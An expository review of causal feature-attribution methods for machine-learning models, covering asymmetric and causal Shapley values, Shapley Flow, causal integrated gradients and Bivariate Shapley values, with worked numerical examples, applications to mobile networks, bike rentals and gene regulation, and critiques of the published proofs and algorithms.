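In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, a model predicts diabetes from a blood glucose reading and the size of the patient's breakfast. Ordinary conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes. Breakfast affects glucose, so the distal choice places breakfast first. Because breakfast size is independent of diabetes, it then gets the correct score of 0.

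Suppose the data contain a receipt for the breakfast instead of a record of what the patient ate. The receipt neither causes the glucose reading nor results from it, so both orders are still allowed and the ASVs equal the ordinary conditional Shapley values. A large bill counts as evidence against diabetes, just as a large breakfast did when no causal order was specified.

### Interactions and the search for root causes

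The distal choice seems to suit engineers who want to know why a system is performing badly. *Causal Explanations for Performance in Radio Networks* (Kelen, Kersch and Benczúr) describes a mobile network in which the tilt of an antenna affects coverage, interference and load, which in turn affect download speed. Ordinary explanations mostly credit the later variables because they are closer to the outcome, so they tend to miss the effect of the tilt.

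They first tried ASVs on artificial data with three independent causes A, B and C, their sum D, and a target equal to twice that sum plus a little noise. A standard model relied on D. Its marginal Shapley values had an average size of 0.79 for D and less than 0.01 for each cause. With A, B and C placed before D, the ASVs were about 0.5 for each cause and 0 for D, which matched the values they had calculated by hand.

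In the real network data, no causal order was known between cell load and the distance of phones from the mast. The average size of the score for distance was 1.34 when distance was added before load and 0.47 when it was added after. ASVs average the two orders, so an engineer sees only 0.91 and not the nearly threefold difference between the orders.

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) describes a more basic problem. Asymmetric Shapley values place a cause before its effects so that it receives the credit it shares with them. This works when a cause and its effect are redundant, because the second feature then has less left to add. But when they interact, the second feature can add more than it could alone, and the credit for the interaction goes to whichever feature comes last.

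Their example uses two independent, normally distributed features with variance 1 and the target T = (2X1 + 2X2)². They score each feature by how much of the target's variance it explains. If X1 joins first, it gets 32 of the total variance of 128 and X2 gets 96, even though the two have identical roles in the formula. Each squared term contributes 32, and the remaining 64 comes from the product 8 · X1 · X2, which explains variance only once both features are known. For the target T = X1 · X2, the feature that joins first gets nothing.

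Kelen and colleagues also construct a case with a real causal link, which addresses the possible objection that no causal order should be imposed on independent features because they have none. Let X2 = X1 + 2Y, where Y is another independent normal variable, and let the target be (X1 + X2)². X1 is now a cause of X2, and the scores are again 32 for the root cause and 96 for its effect. They conclude that ASVs are not always reliable for finding root causes.

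The same thing happens in a real data set on crime in American communities. The share of people aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58% of the variance in violent crime rates, and the share of men who never married explains 9.22%. Together they explain 22.70%, more than the sum of their separate shares, even though their correlation of 0.79 would suggest that they are largely redundant. If age is added first, the marriage variable is credited with 15.12 percentage points, far more than it explains alone.

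As a remedy, Kelen and colleagues propose using ASVs with additive models, which cannot represent this kind of interaction. In the (2X1 + 2X2)² example, the best additive model gives each feature 32 and leaves 64 unexplained, which the analyst can report separately as interaction. They prove that when two features are independent, their scores under an additive model don't depend on the order. For the crime data, the additive model explains 10.83% with both features, and whichever feature is added second gets a lower score than it would alone.

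Additive models can be much less accurate. On data about air pollution in five Chinese cities, the share of unexplained variance rose from 63% to 83%. On the crime data, it rose only from 38% to 41%. Grouping related features and allowing interactions within each group usually reduces the loss of accuracy, but then the scores apply only to whole groups.

Additivity doesn't remove the problem completely either. Suppose X1 = 0.1A + B and X2 = 0.1A − B, where A and B are independent with variance 1, and the target is A. The linear model 5 · X1 + 5 · X2 equals the target because the noise B cancels. Each feature alone explains about 1% of the variance, so whichever is added second gets credit for the other 99%. Kelen and colleagues looked for such pairs in four public data sets and found none.

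Kelen and colleagues also applied ASVs to 19 million records from a mobile network, with 78 features in ten groups and a causal graph drawn up with the help of domain experts. The unrestricted model reduced the variance in download speed from 93.35 to 41.28, and the additive model did worse by only 2.80. Some scores still differed considerably between the models. For example, the feature group describing how the operator had dimensioned the network scored 0.84 with the additive model and 1.59 with the unrestricted one. They take the small overall difference as a sign that the causal order is correct. This seems too generous, because the 2.80 is the difference in fit between two complete models and would be the same under any order.

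### When an order makes the calculation easier

The expert graph for the mobile network allows 1,134 orders of the ten groups. Only 62 different coalitions occur as starting segments of these orders, so Kelen and colleagues could train a separate model for each coalition instead of estimating conditional distributions. Without a causal order, they would have needed a model for each of the 1,024 possible coalitions.

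Knowing the causal order sometimes makes an infeasible calculation feasible. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) gives such a result for naive Bayes distributions, in which one feature is the parent of all the others and the others are independent given the parent. Season, temperature and wind would fit this description if temperature and wind were independent within each season. For such distributions, computing ordinary conditional Shapley values exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class of counting problems, even for a model that uses only one feature. If a #P-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time, with a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, then P would equal NP.

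Companeetz and colleagues prove that ASVs can avoid this difficulty when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution and the same network serves as the causal graph, so that the parent always joins first. ASVs for a family of models are then computable in polynomial time exactly when ordinary Shapley values for that family are computable in polynomial time with fully independent features. Decision trees meet this last condition, but neural networks in general do not.

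The proof relies on the parent joining first in every allowed order, so that its score is the change in expected output when its value becomes known. Once the parent's value is known, the other features are independent, and their ASVs equal the ordinary Shapley values for a distribution in which the parent is fixed. If the analyst didn't know that the parent came first, all orders would be allowed, the ASVs would be ordinary Shapley values, and the problem would be as hard as before. However, the arrows of a naive Bayes network describe only statistical dependence, and Companeetz and colleagues caution that treating them as causal needs a separate justification.

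For causal graphs in the shape of a tree, where each feature has at most one direct cause, they give a more general exact method. To score a feature, they group all orders that place the same set of features before it, which all give the same result. The feature's causes always come before it and its effects always come after it, so the groups differ only in which unrelated features come before it. In a medical network called Child, simplified to remove loops, there were 741 billion allowed orders but only about 2,000 groups per feature on average, and finding all the groups took less than a second. The number of groups can still grow exponentially in a tree with many branches.

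In other graphs, an analyst can sample allowed orders at random. With 1,000 sampled orders, the average error on Child was about 8% of the exact score, and most of the larger relative errors were for scores close to zero. In these tests, Companeetz and colleagues explained decision trees, for which the conditional value function was quick to compute exactly. For most other models, this function must also be estimated, which is another source of error.

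## Using a causal graph: causal Shapley values, Shapley Flow and causal integrated gradients

With asymmetric Shapley values, an analyst can state that season comes before temperature, but not that obesity and sleep apnea share a genetic cause. Heskes and colleagues designed causal Shapley values to use both kinds of knowledge. They keep every order of joining, with equal weight, and put the causal knowledge into the value function:

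v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

v(S) is the model's average output when an intervention sets the features in S to their values in the case being explained. The other features respond if the intervention affects them, and otherwise keep their distribution in the data. The scores satisfy all four Shapley axioms for this v, including symmetry, which ASVs do not satisfy.

For the winter day in the running example, setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature to −0.8 and the expected output to −80. Setting the temperature to −0.5 gives an output of −50. The conditional value function has the same entries, so the causal and conditional Shapley values are both −40 for season and −10 for temperature. They agree only because the model ignores season, so inferring the season from a cold temperature doesn't change the expected output.

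The difference appears with a second model, f(x1, x2) = 20 · x1 + 100 · x2, which predicts −70 for the winter day. Suppose that the expected season for a given temperature is 0.8 · x2.

| Known features | Conditional v | Causal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Season | −100 | −100 |
| Temperature | −58 | −50 |
| Season and temperature | −70 | −70 |

Learning that a day is cold suggests that it is winter, which lowers the conditional value by another 8. Making a day cold doesn't change the season, so the causal value doesn't include this extra drop. The conditional scores are −56 for season and −14 for temperature, and the causal scores are −60 and −10.

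### Direct and indirect effects

Two things change when a feature joins the coalition. The model receives the feature's actual value, and any unknown features that it affects shift in response. Heskes and colleagues call the first change the direct effect and the second the indirect effect. To separate them, they calculate an intermediate quantity in which the model already receives x_i, but the unknown features still behave as if nobody had set feature i:

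direct effect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)] − v(S)

indirect effect = v(S+i) − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The two add up to the change in v. Averaging each of them over all orders splits the whole score.

In the second model, season has a direct effect of −20 whenever it joins the coalition. If it joins before temperature, it also has an indirect effect of −80, because winter makes the unknown temperature colder. If temperature has already joined, its value is fixed and the indirect effect is 0. Averaged over the two orders, season's score of −60 consists of −20 direct and −40 indirect.

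The original model multiplies season by zero, so season's score of −40 is entirely indirect. This partly answers the complaint that such scores credit a feature the model ignores, since a reader can see that season matters here only through temperature. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects, because the unknown features are not affected by the known ones.

### Four graphs for the same data

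Heskes and colleagues compared four causal structures that produce identical data. Marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same for all four structures, but causal Shapley values differ. Each cell below gives the score for season, then the score for temperature.

| Assumed relation | Model: 100 · temperature | Model: 20 · season + 100 · temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: season affects temperature | −40, −10 | −60, −10 |
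| Fork: temperature affects season | 0, −50 | −16, −54 |
| A hidden confounder affects both | 0, −50 | −20, −50 |
| Mutual influence | −40, −10 | −56, −14 |

In the first model, the scores depend only on whether setting the season changes the temperature. It does in the chain and under mutual influence, where v(season) is −80, but not in the fork or with a confounder, where v(season) is 0. The second model uses both features, so the scores also depend on whether setting the temperature changes the season, and they differ across all four graphs.

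Only the chain describes the weather correctly, but the other graphs fit other features. For the fork, Heskes and colleagues use temperature as the first feature and season as the second, with a model that predicts hotel occupation from season. The last two graphs fit the earlier example of obesity and sleep apnea. Obesity's score is now 0 if shared genes cause both conditions, and half of its effect through apnea if each condition worsens the other. ASVs would be −40 and −10 in both cases.

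An analyst can also combine the do-operator with a fixed order of joining. For the chain, this gives −80 and +30, the same as the distal ASVs. Heskes and colleagues treat the choice of orders and the choice of value function as separate decisions. They see one clear advantage in keeping all orders, which is that the scores don't jump when the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength, as ASVs do on XOR. With both XOR inputs at 0 and a link of strength ε from the first to the second, the causal scores over all orders are −¼ and −¼ + ½ · ε. As ε shrinks to zero, both approach −¼, the score each input gets when the two are independent.

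### A recipe for partial knowledge

Computing v(S) for every coalition would normally require a complete causal model. Heskes and colleagues consider that hardly realistic, so their method requires less. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group with more than one feature, the user then judges whether the features vary together, beyond what the earlier groups explain, because a hidden confounder affects them all or because they affect one another. The result is a chain graph, with arrows between the groups and undirected links within them.

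To estimate v(S), the algorithm goes through the groups in causal order and fills in the unknown features:

1. It draws them from their distribution given the values of the earlier groups, whether it took those values from the case or drew them itself.
2. If the features in the group affect one another, it also conditions on the known features in the same group. If a confounder links them, it ignores those known features.
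3. After the last group, it runs the model on the completed list of values. It repeats the whole procedure many times and averages the outputs.

Known features in later groups do not affect the draws, because setting an effect does not change its causes. Each step uses only ordinary conditional distributions, so programmers can adapt existing software for conditional Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues did this, assuming the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

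Marginal and conditional Shapley values are special cases of this method. When all features belong to one group, the method gives marginal Shapley values if a confounder explains all the dependence between them, and conditional Shapley values if the features affect one another.

The printed algorithm mishandles confounded groups. Setting one feature cuts it off from the confounder, but the unset features still share that cause and remain dependent. The paper's formula preserves this dependence, while the pseudocode samples each unset feature independently. The two can therefore give different values of v when the model has interactions.

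The algorithm can also produce unrealistic inputs. In the chain, setting the temperature doesn't constrain the season, so the algorithm can combine a freezing temperature with July. This is a sensible intervention to imagine, but the training data may not include such a day, in which case the model's output is as unreliable as it is with the marginal value function.

### Bikes, dementia and a rejected loan

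Heskes and colleagues applied the procedure to the bike-rental data from Washington, D.C. Their model used seven features: a count of days since January 2011, two numbers for the time of year, and four weather measurements. In the causal order, they placed the day count first, the time of year second and the weather last. They treated the two time-of-year numbers as confounded and the weather measurements as affecting one another.

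For the October and December days at about 13 degrees, the causal Shapley values fall between the marginal values and the ASVs. They also explain the two days differently, since the model predicts few rentals for the October day and many for the December day. Across the test data, the marginal values for the time of year span a much smaller range than the causal values.

This comparison has no correct answer to check against. Heskes and colleagues argue from psychology that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. They also cite two theories of how people assign causes. In one, people average over different scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders. In the other, people mostly credit the root cause when events follow each other in time, which resembles ASVs. Heskes and colleagues leave the question of which scores help people more to user studies.

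The time-of-year features also show a weakness. They are the cosine and sine of the date, which together mark a point on a circle. Setting one and drawing the other as if only a confounder linked them usually gives a point off the circle, which corresponds to no date. An analyst could avoid this by treating the two as a single feature.

A second data set, on dementia, included age, a gene variant called APOE4 and several biological markers. Heskes and colleagues placed the gene before amyloid beta, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, in the causal order, and amyloid beta before the remaining markers. This causal knowledge made little difference to the causal Shapley values, which were quite similar to the marginal ones because the features depend on each other only weakly. ASVs put more emphasis on APOE4 as a root cause.

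Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, object that such scores ignore which causal path was active in the particular case. In their example, a bank rejects all women outright and checks the credit of men only. Alice has bad credit and is rejected, but her credit played no part in the decision because the bank never checked it.

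Suppose that gender and credit are independent, that half of the applicants are men and that half have good credit. The average approval rate is ¼, and knowing either Alice's gender or her credit lowers the expected output to 0. Neither feature affects the other, so the causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones, which are −⅛ each. This even split is the wrong answer to why the bank rejected Alice, though it makes sense as a statement about information, since someone who knew only about her bad credit could already predict the rejection.

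Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that holds fixed parts of what actually happened, such as Alice never having failed a credit check. Computing this score requires a probabilistic causal model that can simulate alternative outcomes for an individual case, whereas causal Shapley values need only a graph and observational data.

### When data and a graph are enough

Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in 2022. These use the same kind of value function but apply it to a real outcome Y, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. The analyst needs a graph that also marks hidden confounders, and an exact calculation needs an expectation under intervention for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. The graph and the observed data must therefore determine the effect of each intervention, a property called identification. They do if the graph has no cycles and no hidden variable affects more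 than one observed variable. The analyst can then multiply the distributions of all variables given their direct causes, leaving out the factors for the variables set by the intervention. With hidden confounders, identification is only sometimes possible, for instance when a fully observed mechanism carries the effect.

It can fail if, for example, obesity worsens sleep apnea and shared genes also raise both. The data contain only the combined slope, say 0.8. With the numbers of the running example, the scores are −40 and −10 if the whole slope is causal, but −15 and −35 if the causal part is only 0.3. More data on the same two variables cannot settle which pair is right. The chain-graph recipe avoids the problem by making the user treat either all of the slope or none of it as causal.

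### Shapley Flow: credit for arrows

Causal Shapley values give each feature one number, or two when split into direct and indirect effects. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) object in *Shapley Flow* that this gives a cause less credit merely because the features it affects are also in the graph. On the winter day, season gets −40, although setting season to winter would change the expected output by −80. *Shapley Flow* proposes giving credit to the graph's arrows instead of its nodes.

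Their method explains the difference between the case at hand and a background case. For the winter day, let the background be a day with a season and a temperature of 0. Suppose that temperature equals 0.8 · season plus noise, which stands for everything else that affects it. The noise on the winter day is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. For the original model, Shapley Flow gives these credits:

| Arrow | Credit |
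|---|---|
| Season → temperature | −80 |
| Noise → temperature | +30 |
| Temperature → prediction | −50 |
| Season → prediction | 0 |

The credit flowing into a feature equals the credit flowing out. Temperature receives −80 from season and +30 from the noise, so it passes −50 on to the prediction.

More generally, a user can draw a boundary anywhere between the sources of the graph and the prediction. The credits on the arrows that cross it always add up to the difference being explained. If the boundary is just before the model, it crosses the two arrows into the prediction, whose credits of 0 and −50 are the marginal Shapley values. If it is just after the sources, season gets −80 and the noise gets +30, which are the distal ASVs. Wang and colleagues interpret the dispute over value functions as a choice of boundary, since everything beyond the boundary counts as the model being explained.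 Shapley Flow gives the credits for all boundaries at once, so the user doesn't have to pick one.

A user can still score each feature by adding up the values on its outgoing arrows, which gives −80 for season and −50 for temperature. These scores add up to −130 instead of −50 because the effect that passes from season through temperature counts twice.

The algorithm starts with every feature at its background value. It follows one path of arrows at a time from a source to the prediction and updates each feature along the way. Every arrow on the path gets credit for the resulting change in output. That change can depend on which paths the algorithm followed earlier. For example, if a model returns 1 when either of two inputs is 1, whichever input is set to 1 second has no effect on the output. The algorithm therefore averages over different orders of the arrows at each branching point.

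Shapley Flow also finishes each path before starting the next. This keeps the credit for an arrow the same wherever the user draws the boundary, so adding detail to a later part of the graph doesn't change the credit given to earlier arrows. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method with this consistency that also satisfies their versions of efficiency, linearity and nullity for every boundary.

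The Shapley Flow paper first tested its method on linear models, where direct and indirect effects can be calculated exactly. Shapley Flow made no errors on either. Marginal Shapley values were correct on direct effects but missed indirect ones, and conditional and asymmetric Shapley values had errors on both. The comparison did not include causal Shapley values, and the correct answers were defined by assuming the graph was right. The results therefore show that the algorithm does what its definition requires, but they don't test whether its graphs are accurate.

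Wang and colleagues used health data from 9,932 people to explain a model's predicted risk of death for a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old. Conditional Shapley values gave age a score of −0.26, as if being older were protective, while the marginal score was +0.1. The negative score came partly from orderings that add blood magnesium before age. This person's magnesium level is typical of someone older than 40, so adding their actual age lowers the expected risk. Shapley Flow does not use magnesium to infer age, because the arrows in its causal graph run only from age to magnesium.

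Another example also predicted income from census data, using a graph similar to Frye and colleagues' causal order. Age, sex, race and native country had arrows to the later features, and every feature had an arrow to the prediction. For one 30-year-old, the marginal, conditional and asymmetric scores all made age look unimportant. According to Shapley Flow, the effects of age were positive along some arrows and negative along others, and these effects nearly canceled out. An average over 1,000 people showed a similar conflict between the direct and indirect effects of both age and sex.

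Such a result could matter if one of the links changes, for instance if occupation comes to depend less on age. But the details are only as accurate as the graph, and Wang and colleagues call their own graphs oversimplified. They also require the user to supply the complete graph, and leave open whether the method could work with a partial one.

### Causal integrated gradients

Shapley-based methods become slow with hundreds or thousands of features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds on integrated gradients, a faster method that works for neural networks and other differentiable models. Integrated gradients moves the input in small steps from a baseline to the case being explained. At each step, it multiplies the model's slope for each feature by that feature's movement and adds the result to the feature's score. The scores add up to the total change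 in output. For the winter day and a baseline of 0 for both features, the scores are 0 for season and −50 for temperature.

Michiels and colleagues use the causal graph to divide credit along this path. They fit a second model, the surrogate, to predict each feature from its direct causes. At every step, they split each feature's change into the part that the surrogate predicts from changes in the feature's causes and a remainder. The causes get credit for the predicted part, and the feature gets credit only for the remainder. The method changes only how credit is divided, and the path is still a straight line from the baseline to the case.

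In the running example, the surrogate predicts a temperature of 0.8 · season. As season moves from 0 to −1, the predicted temperature falls by 0.8, which gives season an attribution of −80. The actual temperature falls by only 0.5, and the difference of +0.3 gives temperature an attribution of +30. These attributions again match the distal ASVs.

The basic version of causal integrated gradients passes credit back along one arrow. A second-order version passes it back along two, which helps when a cause acts through an intermediate feature. If a confounder explains all the dependence between two features, the user draws no arrow between them and the method treats them as ordinary integrated gradients would. If two features share a confounder and one also causes the other, the surrogate can't separate the two influences.

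Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal equations. They held the root features (those without causes in the graph) at their values and calculated how setting each feature to its actual value instead of the baseline truly affected the model's output. They then compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking of the scores.

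For root features, the rankings from causal integrated gradients matched the true ones almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate, while ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse. Both causal methods used the true equations instead of fitted ones, but repeating the test with a fitted surrogate gave nearly the same results for causal integrated gradients. The causal Shapley values were estimated from only 10 sampled feature orders, or 4 when there were 464 or more features, so some of their errors may come from sampling.

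The focus on root features also favors a method that gives these features full credit for their indirect effects. On the winter day, setting season changes the output by −80, which equals its score. Setting the temperature from 0 to −0.5 changes the output by −50, but its score is +30. When Michiels and colleagues compared the rankings for all features, causal integrated gradients was still ahead, but they acknowledge that the method may underrate features in the middle of a causal chain.

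### Finding the genes that regulate others

The main application is in biology, where proteins called transcription factors switch genes on or off. A model that predicts a cell's state may rely on the genes these proteins regulate, so ordinary explanations tend to overlook the transcription factors themselves.

Michiels and colleagues simulated about 10,000 cells with a known gene network and trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed from the activity of more than 2,300 genes. The second-order version was best at recovering the transcription factors that drive the simulation, scoring about 98 on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. Causal Shapley values were too slow to include in the comparison.

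Causal integrated gradients had an advantage in this test because it was given the same network that defined the right answer, so Michiels and colleagues checked whether it was only ranking genes by their position in the graph. They examined cells separately in six transitions between states, each driven by different factors. Causal integrated gradients ranked the right factors significantly higher than other genes in all six. The graph was the same for every cell, so it cannot alone explain why the method favored different factors in different transitions. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, ranked the right factors significantly higher in two transitions, and ordinary integrated gradients did so in none.

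Michiels and colleagues then used real blood cells from eight patients with lupus. Some of the cells had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response, and a neural network learned to identify these treated cells from the activity of 6,941 genes. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these genes, so the researchers took known regulatory links from OmniPath, a curated database, and removed the least supported ones and those that created cycles. The resulting graph had 11,737 arrows but left almost half of the genes unconnected.

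To check the rankings, the researchers used a separate method, SCENIC, to infer which transcription factors respond to interferon. Causal integrated gradients ranked these factors higher than the two other methods did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. Its top 100 genes for one type of monocyte included STAT1, STAT2 and IRF1, which belong to known interferon pathways and were not in the top 100 of either other method.

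It did worse than DeepSHAP at finding differentially expressed genes, meaning those whose activity differs clearly between treated and untreated cells. For B cells, 62.8% of its top 50 genes were differentially expressed, against 98% of DeepSHAP's. In the top 10, the figures were 52% and 100%, and the gap was similar for other cell types.

Michiels and colleagues explain this by noting that regulators often control a response without their own activity changing much. That is plausible, but the evidence for the two results is not equally strong. Researchers can measure differential expression directly, whereas the list of responsive factors comes from another inference method that also draws on curated biological knowledge. Giving a method a graph in which transcription factors are the causes also tends to raise those factors' scores. A stronger test would be to disable the top-ranked regulators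 in the laboratory and measure how much the interferon response weakens. For now, someone looking for markers of exposure has good reason to prefer DeepSHAP, while causal integrated gradients can help identify regulators to investigate.

### Inputs, cost and software

All three methods need access to the model and the case to explain. Their other requirements differ, and n stands for the number of features:

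| Method | What the user supplies | Cost | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | Groups of features in causal order, a judgment on confounding within each group, and training data | Up to 2ⁿ coalitions, each with many draws from conditional distributions | The shapr package |
| Shapley Flow | A complete graph without cycles, a function for each feature given its causes, and at least one background case | All orders of arrows at every branching point, or a random sample of them | Research code from Wang and colleagues |
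| Causal integrated gradients | A complete graph without cycles, a differentiable model, a baseline, and training data for the surrogate | One surrogate to fit, then typically 100 steps per case | Research code from Michiels and colleagues |

Causal Shapley values take about as much computation as conditional ones and considerably more than marginal ones. Heskes and colleagues used seven features in their bike-rental example. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orderings for each explanation, although one is enough if the model and the causal relations are linear. They also had to fit a function for each feature, and they used boosted decision trees to do so.

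For causal integrated gradients, the time per case grows in proportion to the number of features if the graph has few arrows, and with the square of that number if the graph is dense. The interferon analysis took 3.8 hours for 5,090 cells on a server with two GPUs, and almost half of that time went into fitting the surrogate. A variant that averages over 100 baselines took almost 19 hours on the simulated cells, compared with half an hour for a single baseline. The time for sampled causal Shapley values also grows with the square of the number of features, and sampling the feature orders introduces error that only more samples can reduce.

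The most developed software is the R package shapr (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). It estimates conditional Shapley values with a range of statistical methods, and it also computes causal and asymmetric Shapley values if the user supplies causal information. A companion library, shaprpy, makes its core functions available in Python. Most other Shapley packages calculate only marginal values.

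shapr evaluates a random sample of the 2ⁿ coalitions instead of all of them, and fits the scores by weighted regression. It can also pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of all remaining features, to reduce random error. Combined with corrected regression weights, this pairing matched the accuracy of the standard sampling method with 5% to 50% as many coalitions.

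## Learning directed interactions without a causal graph: Bivariate Shapley values

Asymmetric Shapley values, causal Shapley values and Shapley Flow all require the user to know at least which of two features affects the other, for example that season affects temperature. Nobody can supply this for every pair of features when a model uses a thousand genes. Masoomi and colleagues designed Bivariate Shapley values for cases like this. Their method needs only the model, the case to explain and a rule for filling in unknown features. It gives every pair of features two scores, one for each direction.

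### Restricting the value function

To measure how much the other features matter once feature j is known, the method replaces v with a restricted version:

v_j(S) = v(S) if S contains j, and 0 otherwise

It then computes ordinary Shapley values for v_j. If another feature i joins a coalition without j, v_j is 0 before and after, so i gets nothing. If i joins a coalition that contains j, it gets the same change as under v. The result is the Bivariate Shapley value:

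B(i|j) = Σ over S with j and without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S+i) − v(S) )

B(i|j) is the part of i's Shapley value that comes from orders in which j joins before i. On the winter day, the conditional value function gives temperature +30 when it joins after season, and that order has a weight of ½, so B(temperature|season) = +15. Season adds nothing after temperature, so B(season|temperature) = 0. With the marginal value function, the two scores are −25 and 0.

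If an analyst knows only that j comes before i, the ASV of i is its average contribution over the half of all orders in which j precedes i. This equals 2 · B(i|j) if both methods use the same v. For the winter day, it is the +30 that temperature gets when season comes first. The Bivariate Shapley values therefore contain, up to a factor of two, the ASV that each feature would get under each possible statement of the form "j comes before i", but they don't show which of these statements is true.

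If i adds the same amount whichever features joined before it, it doesn't interact with them, and B(i|j) is half of i's Shapley value for every j, as with the −25 above. If i adds nothing once j has joined, B(i|j) is 0. In XOR with two coin flips, each flip contributes only after the other has joined, so B(i|j) is ¼, the flip's entire Shapley value.

Masoomi and colleagues collect the scores in a matrix and draw it as a directed graph, in which the arrow from j to i has weight B(i|j). In the running example, the graph has an arrow of weight +15 from season to temperature and no arrow back. The same restriction works with other explanation methods that score features by removing them, and it can require two or more features to be present.

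### "Surprisingly" in a bad review

The main example is the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which a recurrent neural network classified as negative. The words with the largest Shapley values were "awful", "worst" and "surprisingly", but "surprisingly" had the opposite sign, as if it made the review more favorable.

The directed graph has no arrow from "worst" to "surprisingly". Masoomi and colleagues conclude that "surprisingly" has no influence once "worst" is present, so its large Shapley value is misleading. The graph does have an arrow from "surprisingly" to "worst", so "worst" still matters when "surprisingly" is present.

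To see how this can happen, suppose that "worst" alone raises the model's confidence in a negative review by 0.4, "surprisingly" alone lowers it by 0.2, and the two together raise it by 0.4. "Surprisingly" then has a Shapley value of ½ · (−0.2) + ½ · 0 = −0.1, which comes entirely from the order in which it is added first. Adding it after "worst" changes nothing, so B(surprisingly|worst) is 0. Adding "worst" after "surprisingly" raises the confidence by 0.6, so B(worst|surprisingly) is ½ · 0.6 = 0.3.

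No arrow connects "worst" and "awful". Each has a large Shapley value, but either one is enough for the negative classification, so the second adds nothing. "The" and "movie" have Shapley values of zero and only outgoing arrows, because the three influential words still matter when these two are present.

### The redundancy graph

Masoomi and colleagues call feature i directionally redundant with respect to j if B(i|j) = 0. The two features are mutually redundant if B(j|i) is also 0, as with "worst" and "awful".

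A second graph, the redundancy graph, shows only these relations. It has an arrow from j to i if i is redundant with respect to j. Estimated scores are rarely exactly zero, so in practice the arrow appears whenever the absolute value of B(i|j) is at most some small threshold γ. The arrows mean the opposite of those in the first graph. In the running example, the first graph has an arrow from season to temperature because temperature still matters once the season is known, while the redundancy graph has an arrow from temperature to season because season no longer matters once the temperature is known.

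An algorithm simplifies the redundancy graph by finding groups of features that can all reach one another along the arrows and merging each group into a single node, which leaves no loops. The sources, which have no incoming arrows, are the features or groups that make others redundant, and the sinks, which have no outgoing arrows, are the redundant ones.

The definition of redundancy also covers features the model ignores. If the model ignores a feature and the value function is marginal, B(i|j) is 0 for every j. Two such features even count as mutually redundant, although neither can replace anything. Season is redundant with respect to temperature under the marginal value function because the model ignores season, and under the conditional one because season adds no information once temperature is known.

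For a complete ranking of features, Masoomi and colleagues apply PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, to the first graph. It imagines a walker who moves from feature to feature. In the usual setting, the walker follows an arrow 85% of the time, choosing among the arrows in proportion to their weights, and otherwise jumps to a random feature. The share of time s(i) that the walker spends at feature i is its rank score:

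s(i) = 0.15 · (1/n) + 0.85 · Σ over j of s(j) · w(j→i) / (sum of all weights leaving j)

The walker collects at features that still matter when others are known. "Worst" and "awful" should therefore score high, and "The" and "movie" low.

PageRank can't use negative weights, and the matrix usually contains some, so Masoomi and colleagues transform each weight x into ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. A weight of 0 becomes 0.69 and a weight of −25 becomes nearly 0, so a feature that strongly opposes the prediction ranks below one that is redundant.

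### Is redundancy transitive?

If "awful" makes "terrible" redundant, and "terrible" makes "bad" redundant, we would expect "awful" to make "bad" redundant. Otherwise, it would be hard to speak of groups of interchangeable words. Masoomi and colleagues prove that redundancy is transitive in this way.

Take three features j, i and k. Let ε_j be the largest change, up or down, that i can make by joining any coalition that contains j. Let ε_i be the largest change that k can make by joining any coalition that contains i. Then

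|B(k|j)| ≤ ½ · (2ε_j + ε_i)

The proof looks at what k adds to a coalition S that contains j. If S also contains i, the change is at most ε_i by assumption. If it doesn't, the change can be split into three steps:

v(S+k) − v(S) = [v(S+i) − v(S)] + [v(S+i+k) − v(S+i)] − [v(S+i+k) − v(S+k)]

In the first and third brackets, i joins a coalition that contains j, so each bracket is at most ε_j in size. In the second, k joins a coalition that contains i, so that bracket is at most ε_i in size. Each change is therefore at most 2ε_j + ε_i in size. B(k|j) is a weighted sum of these changes, and the weights add up to ½ because j comes before k in half of all orders.

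The published version has an extra factor of n! in this bound, apparently because the proof counts the orders without dividing by their total number. The mistake is harmless when both ε are zero, since the bound is then zero either way. Otherwise it makes the bound useless, because n! is already 479 million for 12 features.

However, a score of zero doesn't guarantee that ε is zero. With three features, B(i|j) weights what i adds to {j} by 1/6 and what it adds to {j, k} by 1/3. If i adds +2 in the first case and −1 in the second, the score is 2/6 − 1/3 = 0. Feature i then counts as redundant with respect to j, although it changes the output in both cases.

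Such cancellations can break transitivity. Suppose v is 2 for {i, j} and {i, j, k}, 3 for {j, k}, and 0 for every other coalition. Then i adds +2 and −1 as above, so B(i|j) = 0. Feature k adds nothing to any coalition that contains i, so B(k|i) is also 0. But k adds 3 to {j}, so B(k|j) = 3/6 = ½.

Masoomi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that v is monotone, so adding a feature never lowers it. No term in the sum can then be negative, so a total of zero means every term is zero. One monotone choice of v is the mutual information between the known features and the label, which measures how much the features reveal about the label. But their experiments use the probability of the predicted class as v, and adding a word like "surprisingly" can lower that probability. The conditional value function for the winter day isn't monotone either, since it falls from 0 to −80 and then rises to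 −50.

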